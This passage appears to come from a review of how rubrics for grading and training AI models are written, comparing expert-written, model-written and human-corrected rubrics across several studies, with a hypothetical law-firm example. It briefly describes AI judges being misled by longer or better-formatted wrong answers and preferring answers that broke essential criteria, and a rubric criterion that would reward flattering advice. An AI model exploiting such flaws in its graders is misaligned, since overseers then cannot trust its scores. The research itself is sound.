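Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both kinds of rubric on the same task. They gave judges 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54.6 percent of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 82.9 percent of the time with a human-written one. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges in this comparison. Sampling more model-written rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 percent however many it sampled, but reached 75.4 percent with two human criteria per question and 85.3 percent with eight.

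These pairs exaggerate the difference a developer would see in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Without a rubric, two of the seven judges did clearly worse than chance. Even with human rubrics, the judges chose wrongly at least 15 percent of the time. Sometimes they noted that an answer had broken an essential criterion but still preferred it for its clearer explanation.

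Having experts write the rubrics has made much less difference in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8 percent after training with physicians' rubrics, 35.9 percent with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0 percent with rubrics a model wrote without reference answers. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the result fits the EvoRubrics experiments, in which fixed physicians' rubrics were not the best training signal for a test graded by physicians' rubrics.

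The reference answer probably explains part of the contrast, because it contains much of the expert's knowledge and a model can turn it into criteria. The judges in *RubricBench* had only the question. An imperfect rubric may also do less harm in training, which averages over thousands of answers, than in grading a deliberately misleading pair.

Other training studies do not settle the comparison. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with expert rubrics. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, and its score on AdvancedIF, an independent test of instruction following, rose by 8.4 points. An earlier project had gained 6.7 points on that test with model-written rubrics, but used a different model and training method. Mehta and colleagues did only one run, with no matching run on model-written rubrics, so their experiment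 shows that expert rubrics work but not that they work better than model-written ones.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises a generated rubric based on how often sample answers meet each criterion. Its scores were 9 percent more closely aligned with those from expert rubrics than were the scores from the best rival automatic method. That is useful progress, but it doesn't show that the remaining gap is small.

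### Drafts from models, corrections from people

Combining the two could save experts from writing rubrics from scratch. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google on patches for software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each bug report and the correct fix, then drafted a rubric from a template. One developer edited the draft and wrote down the reasons, and a second developer checked the edits.

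The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median correction was 14 percent of the draft's length, and the largest was 70 percent. They deleted text in 39 rubrics, reworded it in 14 and added text to only 3. In 31 rubrics they removed needless constraints, such as a requirement that changes be minimal. In 10 they loosened requirements that would have accepted only patches resembling the known fix.

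The draft clearly left people with less to write, although Shi and colleagues did not measure how much time it saved. The model had seen the correct fix, so its drafts may have covered nearly everything and needed few additions. But people who edit a long, plausible list may also be less likely to notice what is missing than people who write their own.

The researchers then had the same model judge 115 patches, 44 of them valid, once with the draft rubrics and once with the corrected ones. The judge's accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent, entirely because it accepted more valid patches. The paper's figures imply that false negatives fell from 15 to 3, while false positives rose from 19 to 22. False positives are the bigger worry for a developer who wants to use such a rubric as a training reward.

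The comparison is also biased towards the corrected rubrics, because the people who decided which patches were valid used those rubrics. Judges still have good reason to share a rubric, because it makes their verdicts more consistent, whether or not it is the right one. When three developers each wrote their own rubrics, their verdicts on another set of patches agreed only weakly (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three new developers with shared rubrics reached 0.66.

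The three studies that vary who supplied the expertise can be put side by side. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model alone | Model with a reference answer | Expert wrote or corrected the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer, GPT-5.1 as judge | 54.6 | – | 82.9 |
| HealthBench score after training | 32.0 | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Separating valid from invalid patches | – | 70 | 78 |

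None of the three includes a rubric learned from people's edits, so they don't show how such a rubric would compare with an expert's.

The roles can also be reversed, so that a person writes the rubric and a model criticises it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades a user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", explains the marks and suggests changes. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used it wrote better rubrics than those with simpler forms of help, and found it more helpful and closer to their own judgement. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it also helped them revise their writing. A language model scored the results, although two human experts checked that its scores were reasonable. Such feedback can make criteria clearer and better organised, but it is less likely to supply a requirement that neither the user nor the model has thought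 of.

Comparing several attempts at the same task can reveal such requirements. If one agent adds totals to a spreadsheet with live formulas and another uses fixed numbers, the difference shows the rubric's author that a criterion is missing. RubricCraft automates this comparison. When Hasanbeig and colleagues used attempts from three models instead of one, the system repaired 20 rubrics that it would otherwise have accepted. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One kind of harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. But the expert's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so both the models' consensus and the expert's answer need checking.

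### A division of labour for a legal memo

Researchers have tested parts of the following example arrangement, but not the whole. Suppose a law firm wants an agent to draft memos on whether a business tenant can end a lease early.

**A partner fixes the purpose and the prohibitions.** The memo must let the client decide whether to leave. It must never cite a case that does not exist or reveal another client's affairs. Either fault sets the score to zero, whereas in the HealthBench example good points elsewhere could make up for a fault. The partner writes a reason beside each rule. *RubricBench* gives some support for this step. Human criteria helped most on safety questions, where they raised judges' accuracy from between 25 and 39 percent to about 90 percent. This result is about grading and doesn't show that a model trained under such prohibitions would break them less often.

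**A model can propose criteria based on edits.** The firm's lawyers often move a memo's conclusion to the top and delete cases from other states, so the model proposes two criteria: the memo opens with its conclusion, and it cites only cases from the state whose law governs the lease. Existing methods have learned criteria from edits and comments with some success, but mostly with simulated users or synthetic comments.

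The firm accepts or rejects changes to the rubric by checking them against lawyers' decisions on 60 memos that neither the agent nor the rubric writer has seen. The lawyers accepted 30 and sent back the other 30. The table shows how many would pass under each version of the rubric.

| Rubric | Accepted memos that pass | Returned memos that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| With "opens with its conclusion" | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
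| With "cites only the governing state's cases" | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The first criterion advances, but the second fails because several good memos cited another state's case on a point the governing state's courts had never decided.

The first result could still be luck. If a worthless criterion failed three of the 36 passing memos at random, there would be about a 3 percent chance that all three were returned ones. If the firm tried 20 such criteria on the same memos, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one looked this good. The firm therefore needs fresh decisions from time to time. EvalGen used people's grades in a similar way to choose between checks, but most methods that test rubric revisions during training rely on a model's judgement.

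**A named person approves the change.** The partner reads the proposed criterion and the edits behind it, records a reason and puts the new version into use. This step matters most when a bad criterion passes the previous step. Suppose the lawyers tend to accept memos that call the client's position strong. A criterion that rewarded this would match the held-out decisions well, but the partner should still refuse it because the client needs accurate advice. Google's second developer had a similar role, but the experiment compared only the drafts with the final rubrics, so it does not show what the second developer contributed.

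The firm could test the whole arrangement on memos written after the last change. It could grade them with both the partner's original rubric and the revised one, then check which score better predicts the decisions of lawyers who have seen neither.
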